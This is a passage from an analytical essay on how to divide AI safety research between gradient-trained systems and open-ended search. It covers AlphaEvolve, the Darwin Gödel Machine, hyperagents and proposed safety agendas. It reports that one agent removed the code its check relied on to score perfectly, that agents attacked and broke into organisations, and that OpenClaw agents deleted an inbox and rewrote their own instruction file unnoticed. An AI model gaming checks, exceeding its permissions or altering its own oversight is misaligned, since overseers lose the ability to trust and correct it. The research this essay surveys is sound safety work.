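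Byrnes answered that this kind of learning is too shallow. He thought a general AI would have to build new ideas on top of other new ideas, as people do when they learn linear algebra, and would need to change its weights to do so. Shah suggested that it could write what it learned to an external memory instead. He also doubted that most people would meet Byrnes's standard, especially without pen and paper. Today's agents do keep notes in files while they work, as Shah suggested, but it is still an open question whether notes are enough for general AI.

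Neither answer settles where safety researchers should work. If Shah is right, ordinary gradient training towards a fixed objective found the learning algorithm, which doesn't make open-ended search more likely. If Byrnes is right, the case for focusing on scaled gradient training is weaker too, because he didn't expect larger versions of GPT-3 to become general AI. He expected people to invent better learning algorithms, as they had invented GPT-3's transformer architecture.

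Byrnes also argues that a learner found by search would run more slowly than one written by a programmer, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. A large neural network can imitate a computer's memory or sort a list, but mostly by multiplying matrices. A programmer who knew what the network was doing could instead use the chip's own memory or an ordinary sorting program. Byrnes had not measured the slowdown, and neither had a commenter who expected it to be well below tenfold because developers can choose an architecture that suits the hardware.

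The information and speed arguments are weakest against hybrids, in which a language model proposes the candidates for a search. The bit count assumes that the search starts with no knowledge and learns only from which candidates win. A language model brings knowledge from its training, so the tests only have to choose among ideas that are already sensible. If the model writes its proposals as ordinary code, they can use the hardware efficiently, and people have some chance of reading them.

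### Researchers can test their methods

Someone who expects open-ended AI to matter might still not want to study its safety yet, because researchers would have to guess what future open-ended systems will be like. With gradient-trained models, they can test a new safety method now and fix it where it fails.

Safety researchers have had to guess before what form advanced AI would take. Early writers on alignment, such as Nick Bostrom in 2014, mostly framed the problem in terms of symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules) or older forms of machine learning. When deep learning took over, researchers had to work out how the danger could arise from training a neural network, for example if a model learned to exploit mistakes in its reward and hide that it was doing so. The early work was still useful because the worry that a capable system would seek power carried over,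 but only people who could look at real networks were able to fill in the details.

Access to capable models also makes some ambitious tests possible. Suppose developers want AI to do theoretical research on alignment but can't tell whether its results are any good. One proposal is to try the same methods on string theory first, while keeping some expert physicists out of the process. Those physicists could then check whether the AI had reproduced important results. Success would give developers some reason to trust the methods on alignment, where they can't check the answers.

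Good results on current models can be misleading, however. Taylor and colleagues (2016) require that solutions also work on systems much more capable than today's. They consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of some strategy. Such a solution could pass every current test and then fail once models improved. So the ability to test is most valuable for methods that don't depend on the weaknesses of current models.

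Researchers can also test some parts of open-ended AI now. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* includes a passage in which Pope considers two ways AI progress could speed up: AI that helps to advance AI, and AI that learns continually and explores for itself. He thinks neither would suddenly produce an optimiser many times faster than any before it, and that researchers can assess the risks of both by experimenting on current systems.

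Pope means this as reassurance about the pace of progress, but it also weakens the case against dedicated work. Exploration without a fixed target is a large part of what makes a system open-ended, and if researchers can study it now, they don't have to rely on guesswork. They can run POET or build a small hybrid around an existing language model. The objection about guesswork still holds for building general AI from scratch, because researchers can't yet run a from-scratch process that produces anything close to it.

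### Gradient-trained agents already cause serious failures

In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably carried out a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

Both companies build their agents by scaled gradient training. Researchers already know that these systems can do damage, and can help straight away if they find a remedy. Remedies may also become more valuable as the companies make their agents more capable and give them more to do.

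The incidents are strong evidence that safety work on these agents is unfinished, but weaker evidence about where one more researcher would do the most good. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to put its own staff on the problem. An academic or a charity may add less there than on a problem no company has had to face yet. However, a company may fix the embarrassing symptom and neglect the cause, which would still leave outsiders plenty to do.

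Some remedies don't depend on how developers built the agent. A misconfigured test environment is dangerous with any capable agent inside it, including one produced by open-ended search. Better isolation would help on all three routes, which is a reason to do this work but not to favor gradient-trained systems.

### From the dominant route to nearly all the effort

Scaled gradient training produces today's most capable systems. These systems are already failing in serious ways, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. These reasons justify giving them a large share of safety research, but justifying nearly all of it requires several more assumptions.

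One assumption behind this view is that scaled gradient training will remain dominant. The relevant method is the one people use to build the first general AI, which may differ from the one behind the best systems in 2026. Better gradient-trained models also make better components for hybrids that include open-ended search, so progress in gradient training could lead to more open-ended systems. Anyone who wants to concentrate safety research on gradient training alone therefore needs a reason to think that open-ended search will remain unimportant even when very capable models can run it.

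A high probability that AI will be developed by one route wouldn't by itself justify concentrating safety research on that route. Byrnes wants more effort to go into planning for whichever scenario is likelier, but he also says he has no idea which would make it easier to build safe AI. If the less likely route were much more dangerous, or if safety work on it had barely begun, an additional researcher might do more good there.

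The inequality from the case for early work, turned round, shows what someone has to believe to reject dedicated work altogether:

$$a-c\le\frac{1-p}{p}\,b.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are what dedicated and ordinary work achieve on an open-ended route, and $b$ is what ordinary work achieves on the gradient-only route. If $p$, the probability of an open-ended route, is 10%, the limit on $a-c$ is nine times $b$. If $p$ is 30%, the limit is about 2.3 times $b$. Spending nothing on dedicated work is justified only if $a-c$ stays below the limit even for the first dedicated researcher, who can pick the easiest and most important problem.

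Two good arguments support that position without claiming that $p$ is tiny. The first is that ordinary work might carry over so well that $c$ is close to $a$, as it would if Shah is right that the safety problems are the same. The second is that $a$ might be very small because nobody can make useful progress on systems that don't exist. The lack of feedback supports the second argument more for the from-scratch route than for hybrids that researchers can build now.

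Diminishing returns are a problem for both defences. Christiano's bound of $1/q_{\max}$ applies to the first unit of effort, which should go to the most likely possibility. A reader of his post pointed out that a single person does better by concentrating, but a group of researchers would cover each of the more likely approaches to reduce the risk of backing the wrong one. Christiano's own conclusion allows for this, because prosaic AI could be the largest focus of alignment research with 40 of the next hundred researcher-years or with 95.

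Concentrating on scaled gradient training also looks better if researchers can switch later. Christiano thought that if alignment turned out to be very easy, researchers could solve it soon and move on to other things. Work on open-ended systems could then come later, as long as there was enough warning about those systems and the work didn't take many years. Clune doubts that either condition would hold.

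## How likely is it that open-ended methods will matter?

The arguments on both sides depend on $p$, the probability that general AI arrives by an open-ended route. Until recently there was little evidence about $p$ beyond analogies with evolution. Since 2025 several groups have published results from evolutionary searches that use language models, and Google now relies on one such search in its data centres. But almost all of these systems optimise a score that people fixed in advance, so they are weaker evidence for open-ended search than they first appear.

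### AlphaEvolve

Random mutation is a slow way to improve a computer program because most random changes break it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write the changes instead. The user normally supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt for Google's Gemini models to alter. A fast model generates many ideas, and the most powerful one adds more considered suggestions. The evaluator scores the new programs, and AlphaEvolve stores them for use in later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection.

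Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains from using the system inside Google. One scheduling rule, in use for more than a year at the time of the report, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A better way of splitting up a large matrix multiplication sped up one routine in Gemini by 23% and cut the model's training time by 1%. Researchers also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

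The 1% measures how much this kind of search has contributed to making a leading model. If the routine now does 23% more work per second, it takes $1-1/1.23$, or about 19%, less time. For that to save 1% of the total, the routine must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

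A more interesting possibility is a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models that run AlphaEvolve. Suppose the first round brings a gain of $x$ and each later round brings $g$ times as much as the one before. The total is

$$x+gx+g^2x+\dots=\frac{x}{1-g}\quad\text{if } g<1,$$

and it grows without limit if $g\ge 1$. With $x=1\%$ and $g=\tfrac12$, the whole series adds up to 2%. Google hasn't published enough to estimate $g$. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year in public, describes it as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It also credits the system with finding better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

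All of these numbers come from Google. Outsiders have at least reproduced the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve is still directed search, because it needs an evaluator that ranks programs. Setting up the evaluator can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. If AlphaEvolve cut a future Gemini's training time by a few per cent and that Gemini became general AI, it would have done so by the gradient-only route.

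### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows more from open-endedness research. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are impossible for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-authored, replaces the proof with a test. The program changes its own code, and the researchers measure whether it has become better at programming.

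A run starts with a single coding agent, in this case a language model with tools to run commands and to view or overwrite whole files. The run changes only the code around the model, not the model itself.

In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

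Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real Python projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark the two scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The successful changes were the kind a human engineer might make, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

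The researchers removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

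Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad change handicapped everything built on it. The version that always picks the best agent is the most useful comparison, because it lacks only the ability to branch from weaker agents. Its lower scores support Clune's argument about dead ends, which POET had illustrated with a crouching walker. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not luck.

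Switching to a different gradient-trained model raised the Polyglot score about as much as the whole evolutionary search did, and doing both added little more. The Polyglot agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the *starting* agent scored 32.0% without any evolution, slightly more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude.

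SWE-bench gave nearly the opposite result. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Some of what the search found was clearly useful beyond the model it was found with. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models have let developers simplify the surrounding code on current coding benchmarks. They expect harder tasks to keep needing that code, though this is only a guess.

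The system is less open-ended than the paper's title suggests. People chose the benchmarks, and the system can't change its own rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues say that a true open-ended process might change the tasks along with the agents. They also leave for future work letting an agent retrain its own language model, the source of most of its capability. They have shown that an idea from open-endedness research, keeping odd and unpromising candidates as stepping stones, can greatly improve a directed search.

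### An agent that gamed its check

In a side experiment, the same system was supposed to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Each agent tried three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each. It earned one point for avoiding imitation and, only if it earned that point, could earn another for really using tools in every call.

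Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it hadn't fixed the underlying fault. Against instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers the check relied on.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this sort of gaming happened more often when the code was left visible. The failure comes from optimising a fixed score, so it can also happen outside open-ended search, but it affects how fast the hybrid route can advance. A search that rewrites its own code can improve its score without improving at the task. If people have to inspect the winners to tell whether this has happened, the search can't run much faster than they can inspect them.

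### The 2026 successors

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns an agent's failures into a proposal for the next change. They designed it for programming, and it works badly elsewhere. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system edit this step too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. Clune is also a co-author of this paper, and much of the team worked at Meta.

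Researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 iterations, the median score over five runs had risen from 0.0 to 0.71 on the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot. The starting agent scored zero on the papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise exaggerates the improvement. A hand-built paper reviewer scored 0.63. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these tasks scored 0.59 on the papers and 0.35 on the robot, and the difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore replaced some expert labour, but the experiment doesn't show that they do better than the experts.

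A second experiment gives better evidence about feedback loops. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them changing, and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which was an unfamiliar task. In 50 iterations the original meta agent made almost no progress, while the evolved ones made a lot. They had learned general methods for improving agents, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring $g$, but it covers one transfer, not a series of rounds. *Hyperagents* says that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

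Others are trying variations. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem. Hyperagents had fixed tasks, fixed scoring and, in the main experiments, fixed rules for choosing parents, so *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) overstates its openness by calling it, along with a related system, "fully open-ended".

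### Generated training environments

Clune's third pillar, generating training environments automatically, is becoming routine engineering. AI agents learn to use computers through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and writing thousands of these tasks by hand is expensive.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys how researchers now automate the building of environments for language models. In Scale-SWE, one AI agent builds a software environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break working environments to produce examples of errors. Another method turns pages from Wikipedia and the wider web into interactive environments.

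*Envs-FORGE* (2026) is the closest to POET. It starts from an existing task for an agent that works in a command-line terminal, and decides whether a language model should make the task harder, make it easier or vary it. It aims for a task near the edge of what the agent can do, much as POET discarded courses that were too hard or too easy. The study was small, with each of the four methods it compared producing 100 verified environments and using between 2.27 million and 2.88 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That is fewer than 30,000 tokens per environment, which is few enough to produce environments on a far larger scale.

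The quality of generated environments is a harder problem than their cost. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with a domain definition, generates tools and a database for it, and builds tasks by sampling chains of tool use. Environments made this way tend to be idealised, so agents train without the imperfections of the real tools and databases they will use. The domain definition also limits what the generator can produce, as POET's list of stump heights and gap widths did.

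For now, generated environments are mostly used for scaled gradient training. They are also the most likely way for that training to become open-ended without anyone choosing a new approach. A laboratory could let its generator invent new kinds of task as the agents improve, and stop supplying lists of target skills because training worked better without them. At some point a large part of the progress would come from open-ended search, and the gradient-only route would have become the hybrid one. Published pipelines are still far from this, since they start with tasks, software projects or domains that people picked. The large laboratories are harder to judge because they disclose little about how they make their training tasks.

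### Evolution in place of gradients

Clune's outer loop could use evolution where gradients are impractical, such as when nobody can trace an error back through a candidate's whole lifetime of learning. For a long time, it was doubtful whether evolutionary methods could handle networks with billions of weights.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies can at least fine-tune large networks, meaning adjust them after their main training. The same method trained POET's walkers by making copies of each one with small random changes and scoring them. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for much smaller networks, but Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 per step for models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

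The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of two standard reinforcement-learning methods raised it to 55.1%. Evolution strategies did better than both reinforcement-learning methods on all seven models tested.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result with two small models and four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO, one of the two standard methods, beat evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. Both teams tested Llama with 1 billion weights on the same puzzle. They got similar scores with evolution strategies, 16.8% and 15.2%, but with GRPO Qiu and colleagues scored at most 14.5%, while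 Abdi and colleagues scored 37.6%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well each team got GRPO to work, and Abdi and colleagues suggest that its implementation or settings may explain the difference.

They also found that evolution strategies damaged older skills. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way had nearly stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps. As training continued, its score on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10%, while the score of the model trained with GRPO held steady. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged. Evolution strategies changed nearly all of them, and after 500 steps the total change was about a thousand times larger than with GRPO. The experiment used only one model and one test of older skills. It also used a population of only 30 copies, and larger populations may do less harm.

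Other researchers are making the method cheaper. A nudge to a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns normally takes $mn$ random numbers. EGGROLL, a method introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), multiplies two thin matrices instead:

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top},$$

where $A$ is $m\times r$ and $B$ is $n\times r$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=1$, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The combined update can still be complex, because it averages many different nudges. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that the shortcut adds $2(m+n+1)/r$ to a noise factor of $mn+1$, which in this example is an increase of about 0.1%. The catch is that the factor was enormous to begin with. Evolution strategies give a very noisy estimate of which way to move, and the shortcut also introduces a small bias.

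In one comparison of next-token prediction, EGGROLL scored 3.40 bits per byte and ordinary gradient training scored 3.58 (lower is better). Both scores are far worse than a modern language model's, so the result doesn't show that evolution could replace gradient training in the main training of large models.

Even if it could, $p$ would hardly change, because these teams use evolution strategies as directed search, to maximise a reward that people chose. Evolution strategies would help the open-ended routes only indirectly, by giving an outer loop another way to adjust very large systems.

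### What from-scratch systems have shown

DeepMind's XLand, described in 2021, is the best-known attempt to get broad ability from generated tasks without human data. It is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates landscapes, opponents and goals. The agents learned by reinforcement learning over five generations. Each generation supplied opponents for the next, and the training tasks adapted to the agents' progress. After training, they could play games they had never seen, and sometimes used trial and error to find an arrangement of objects that satisfied a goal.

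The XLand agents also had odd weaknesses. An agent that could use a ramp to climb usually failed to use one to cross a gap, and agents seldom built more than one ramp. Shah predicted in the Alignment Newsletter that they would fail in any environment that didn't look very similar to XLand, and at goals that XLand's goal language couldn't express, such as moving all the pyramids near one another. He thought they had learned general strategies for one class of games, which is much narrower than general problem-solving.

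Shah argued that a network learns to handle a feature of the world only if that feature varied during training. An agent that has only walked to yellow pyramids may learn nothing about red ones. A process that starts from scratch therefore needs variety in everything that matters, and somebody has to build a generator that can produce it. Text written by people already varies in a huge number of ways and costs little to collect, which helps explain why language models became general so much sooner.

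AdA extended this line of work, but Hughes and colleagues estimate that it stayed open-ended for only about a month. No from-scratch process has produced anything close to a language model's range of abilities. This is some evidence against the from-scratch route, but less than it seems, because companies have used vastly more computing power on scaled gradient training than anyone has used on worlds like XLand.

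### Automated research is a different thing

Much of the excitement about self-improving AI is about systems that do the work of AI researchers. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude models lead under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is rough, but the way it was measured is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

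The effect on the speed of progress seems to be smaller. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35$$

times as fast. Doubling the pace would require either half the work to vanish or the remaining work to speed up as well. METR's estimate for the company, though uncertain, did come out near a doubling for one year.

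Research automation and open-ended search can occur separately. POET is largely open-ended and does no research. A coding agent does research when it speeds up a training run at its manager's request, but its search has a fixed target. The two overlap only when an AI chooses its own research problems and builds on whatever turns out to be interesting, with no target set in advance. That is roughly what Recursive Superintelligence says it wants to build, but Anthropic's index doesn't measure it.

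The value of $p$ depends heavily on whether automated research counts as open-ended. Under the narrower definition, which excludes it, open-ended search has so far made little measured contribution to training leading models. Even AlphaEvolve, which is directed, is reported to have cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. If automated research counts, a quarter of one leading laboratory's work already qualifies, and $p$ is close to the probability that AI does much of the research leading to general AI.

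Automated research deserves plenty of attention from safety researchers, but it belongs with the gradient-only route unless the search itself becomes open-ended. Let $r$ be the probability that general AI arrives through automated research without any important open-ended search. Counting those cases as open-ended would raise $p$ to $p+r$. But the systems doing the research in those cases are gradient-trained agents with assigned goals, which ordinary safety research already studies. Dedicated work would add almost nothing there, so $a-c$ is close to zero and the larger $p$ does not strengthen the case for dedicated work.

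### What anyone has said about the odds

Very few people have stated a probability that applies to these routes, and none of the stated figures separates all three.

The closest estimate for the gradient-only route is Christiano's 2016 judgement that prosaic AI had more than a 10% chance. That figure is a lower limit from before large language models existed, and prosaic AI can include hybrids, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the probability of an open-ended route. Everything measured since then favours the gradient-only route as the leading candidate, but it's hard to say by how much.

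No one seems to have published a probability for the hybrid route. The 2025 and 2026 experiments make it much more credible than it was when Clune wrote about AI-GAs, because they show that language models are good at proposing changes and that keeping archives of weaker candidates helps. The hybrid route's measured contribution to training leading models is still small. Any estimate would also be unusually sensitive to definitions, since people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a laboratory with an inventive task generator counts as gradient-only.

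Nobody has stated a probability for the from-scratch route either. Byrnes couldn't imagine its full form succeeding, while Clune thought in 2019 that AI-GAs were more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first. On present evidence, the from-scratch route looks clearly the least likely of the three. Clune now calls self-improving AI inevitable, but a gradient-trained model that automated its own training would fulfil that prediction, so it is little evidence for any particular route.

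Someone dividing a research budget can still ask how high $p$ would have to be. Rearranging the earlier inequality, the next researcher does more good on dedicated work when

$$p>\frac{b}{(a-c)+b}.$$

The threshold is 20% if dedicated work has an advantage of $4b$ over ordinary work on an open-ended system, and 5% if the advantage is $19b$. Someone who is unsure whether the hybrid route has a 10% or a 40% chance can still be confident that the chance is above 5%.

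## What safety research on open-ended systems exists, and what has it found?

A low threshold for $p$ supports dedicated work only if that work achieves something. The main evidence is a research agenda from 2020, position papers from 2025 and 2026, and several recent experiments on AI agents that change themselves. The experimenters found serious failures and partial remedies. But nearly all of these agents worked on tasks that people had set, so it is hard to tell whether open-endedness would make the failures worse.

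### Control at one remove

What an experimenter wants (the *ideal objective*, which normally includes not harming anyone) can differ from what a search rewards (its *explicit incentives*). Ecoffet and colleagues add a third level, the *agent incentives*, which are what the resulting agents pursue if they can learn for themselves.

Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people developed incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire. Hunger kept our ancestors alive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

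Directed search can go wrong in similar ways. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. But its designer can see what was wrong with the reward and change it. In an open-ended search, a mismatch between incentives and results is not a sign of a mistake, and it may take a long time to see what the incentives produce. Ecoffet and colleagues compare designing these incentives to regulating an economy or handing out research grants, and infer that safety may be harder to achieve than in directed search.

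Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem did serious damage without solving it. The breeders controlled which foxes reproduced, whereas the bees and toads were loose in an ecosystem. If the comparison holds for software, containing an open-ended search may matter as much as choosing good incentives for it.

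Ecoffet and colleagues also doubt that agents should always follow the incentives of the search. People use contraception and care about justice and intellectual life, all of which a process that strictly enforced reproduction would have eliminated. Alignment research mostly tries to stop an AI's goals from drifting away from its designers' goals, but some drift might be how an open-ended search produces an agent worth having.

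The weakness of this argument is that the people who approve of the outcome got their values from the process that produced it. An AI that outgrew its incentives could likewise end up with values that it endorsed but that horrified us. Ecoffet and colleagues note that agents would be more likely to reach our moral judgements if moral truths are objective, but philosophers still dispute whether they are.

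### The experiments proposed in 2020

The 2020 agenda offers few confident recommendations. It mainly proposes experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous, to find out how much control is possible.

Researchers would measure predictability by running a search for a fixed time, copying its whole state, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar things, their shared history has largely determined the outcome. If they diverge, the outcome still depends on chance, and a safety test of one run is a poor guide to another. Biologists have long argued about the same question, whether humans would appear again if evolution started over.

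Researchers would measure steering by training a controller that receives an exact statement of what the experimenter wants and chooses the explicit incentives for an open-ended search. The controller would learn from how well the resulting agents match the statement. This would test whether anyone could steer the search if the hard problem of stating what people want were already solved. With fewer resources, researchers could instead vary the selection pressures and settings widely and look for any that reliably change the outcome.

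Ecoffet and colleagues also propose testing whether a search can find good things without ever producing bad ones along the way. One test would use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best example it has found in each of many categories, or niches. Researchers would list wanted and unwanted niches, and the algorithm would pass if it reached a high standard in every wanted niche without ever producing a good example of an unwanted one. In a simpler test, a robot would have to discover as many different behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes it crash into a wall. Both tests are difficult because the algorithm has to predict whether a candidate is dangerous before running it.

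The agenda also calls for automatic interpretability, meaning methods that require little human labour to work out how a network functions. Existing methods often suit particular architectures and may not work if an open-ended search produces a new one. As a first step, researchers could try existing methods on agents from current open-ended searches to see where the methods fail.

A last proposal concerns agents that behave well in simulation but badly in the real world. Testing for this with robots is slow and expensive, so researchers could train agents in a rough simulator and test them in a more accurate one. With POET, they could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine.

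Researchers have since tried a version of another idea from the agenda, guiding the search with learned models of human preferences. Their "models of interestingness" estimate which new artifacts people would find novel and relevant. These models mainly help make a search productive, and they can be wrong about what people value.

Researchers have made much less progress on the rest of the agenda, which looks mostly unfinished after six years. Zhang and colleagues came close to the predictability experiment with three repeat runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on one benchmark, but they compared scores, not how different the resulting agents were. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) still lists constrained exploration, interpretability and safety benchmarks as directions for future work.

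### Are the risks distinctive?

Sheth and colleagues called for dedicated research in 2025 and followed with a 2026 paper, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted as a position paper. They argue that open-ended AI poses a distinct class of risks that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to handle alone. This claim matters most for the budget, because dedicated work achieves more than ordinary safety work only if the risks are distinct.

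Unpredictability comes first. Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which an open-ended system always goes on to produce something harder to predict. Let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time $t$, and $h(A_{t'})$ the harm done by a later artifact $A_{t'}$. The observer's estimate of the risk is

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t],$$

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is at most some limit $\epsilon$. A safety certificate fails over time if

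$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

A system that makes scientific discoveries could pass every check on its early work and later find something that helps people build a biological weapon.

Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knows at time $t$, so it describes a danger that the observer can already foresee. It doesn't cover the worst case, in which $R_t(A_{t^*})$ is low and the artifact turns out to be harmful anyway.

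Novelty also doesn't imply danger. How dangerous an unpredictable system is depends on what it can do and what it can access. POET's courses can surprise people but can't hurt anyone, because they exist only in a two-dimensional simulator. When Sheth and colleagues apply the formula to alignment, they acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply failure.

Their argument about traceability is more convincing. Safety researchers often find the cause of a behaviour by changing one thing and comparing the results. In an open-ended search, a small early change can alter everything after it, so the comparison no longer isolates a cause. A search with no fixed objective is also hard to reproduce. The predictability experiment from 2020 could measure how bad this is in practice.

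Other risks listed by Sheth and colleagues are less specific to open-endedness. They warn of wasted resources, citing FunSearch, a program-search system that took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. Heavy use of computation is hardly a safety problem, and it also occurs in systems that optimise a score, as FunSearch did. They also warn that fast machine discovery could outpace institutions and leave people with less say in scientific progress, but automated research with assigned goals could do the same.

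They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this, and a more efficient safety check might let developers run a search faster at the same level of risk. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its users shared over 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Popular software often has this problem, but it is more serious when agents can install skills for themselves.

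The most vivid incidents also come from OpenClaw. One agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. As its working memory filled up, it condensed its records, lost the instruction and began deleting the inbox. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

These agents were working on tasks users had assigned. Sheth and colleagues call the incidents precursors. They concede that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed and that several of the risks appear in weaker form in partly adaptive systems. The difference is therefore one of degree, so ordinary agent safety research would cover part of each risk, and the gap between $a$ and $c$ would be smaller than the word "distinct" suggests.

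Much of the research they request would suit any long-running agent: monitors that pass suspicious cases to stronger reviewers, safety training that developers keep updating, and repeated testing. Two requests are more specific to open-ended systems. One is to keep exploration within a small distance of behaviours known to be safe. The other is a complexity budget, which limits how much more complicated each new artifact can be than the last, so that human reviewers can keep up.

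Both need care because small steps add up. If each new artifact can differ from its parent by at most $\epsilon$, then after $n$ steps it can be as far as $n\epsilon$ from the original. The limit gives reviewers time, but safety still depends on how good their checks are at each step. Researchers could test this with few resources by using the wanted and unwanted niches of the 2020 agenda.

### What a fair test would compare

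Since late 2025, researchers have tested how agents' safety changes when they learn from their own work. These agents, usually called "self-evolving", may store notes, write their own tools, change their standing instructions or retrain their models.

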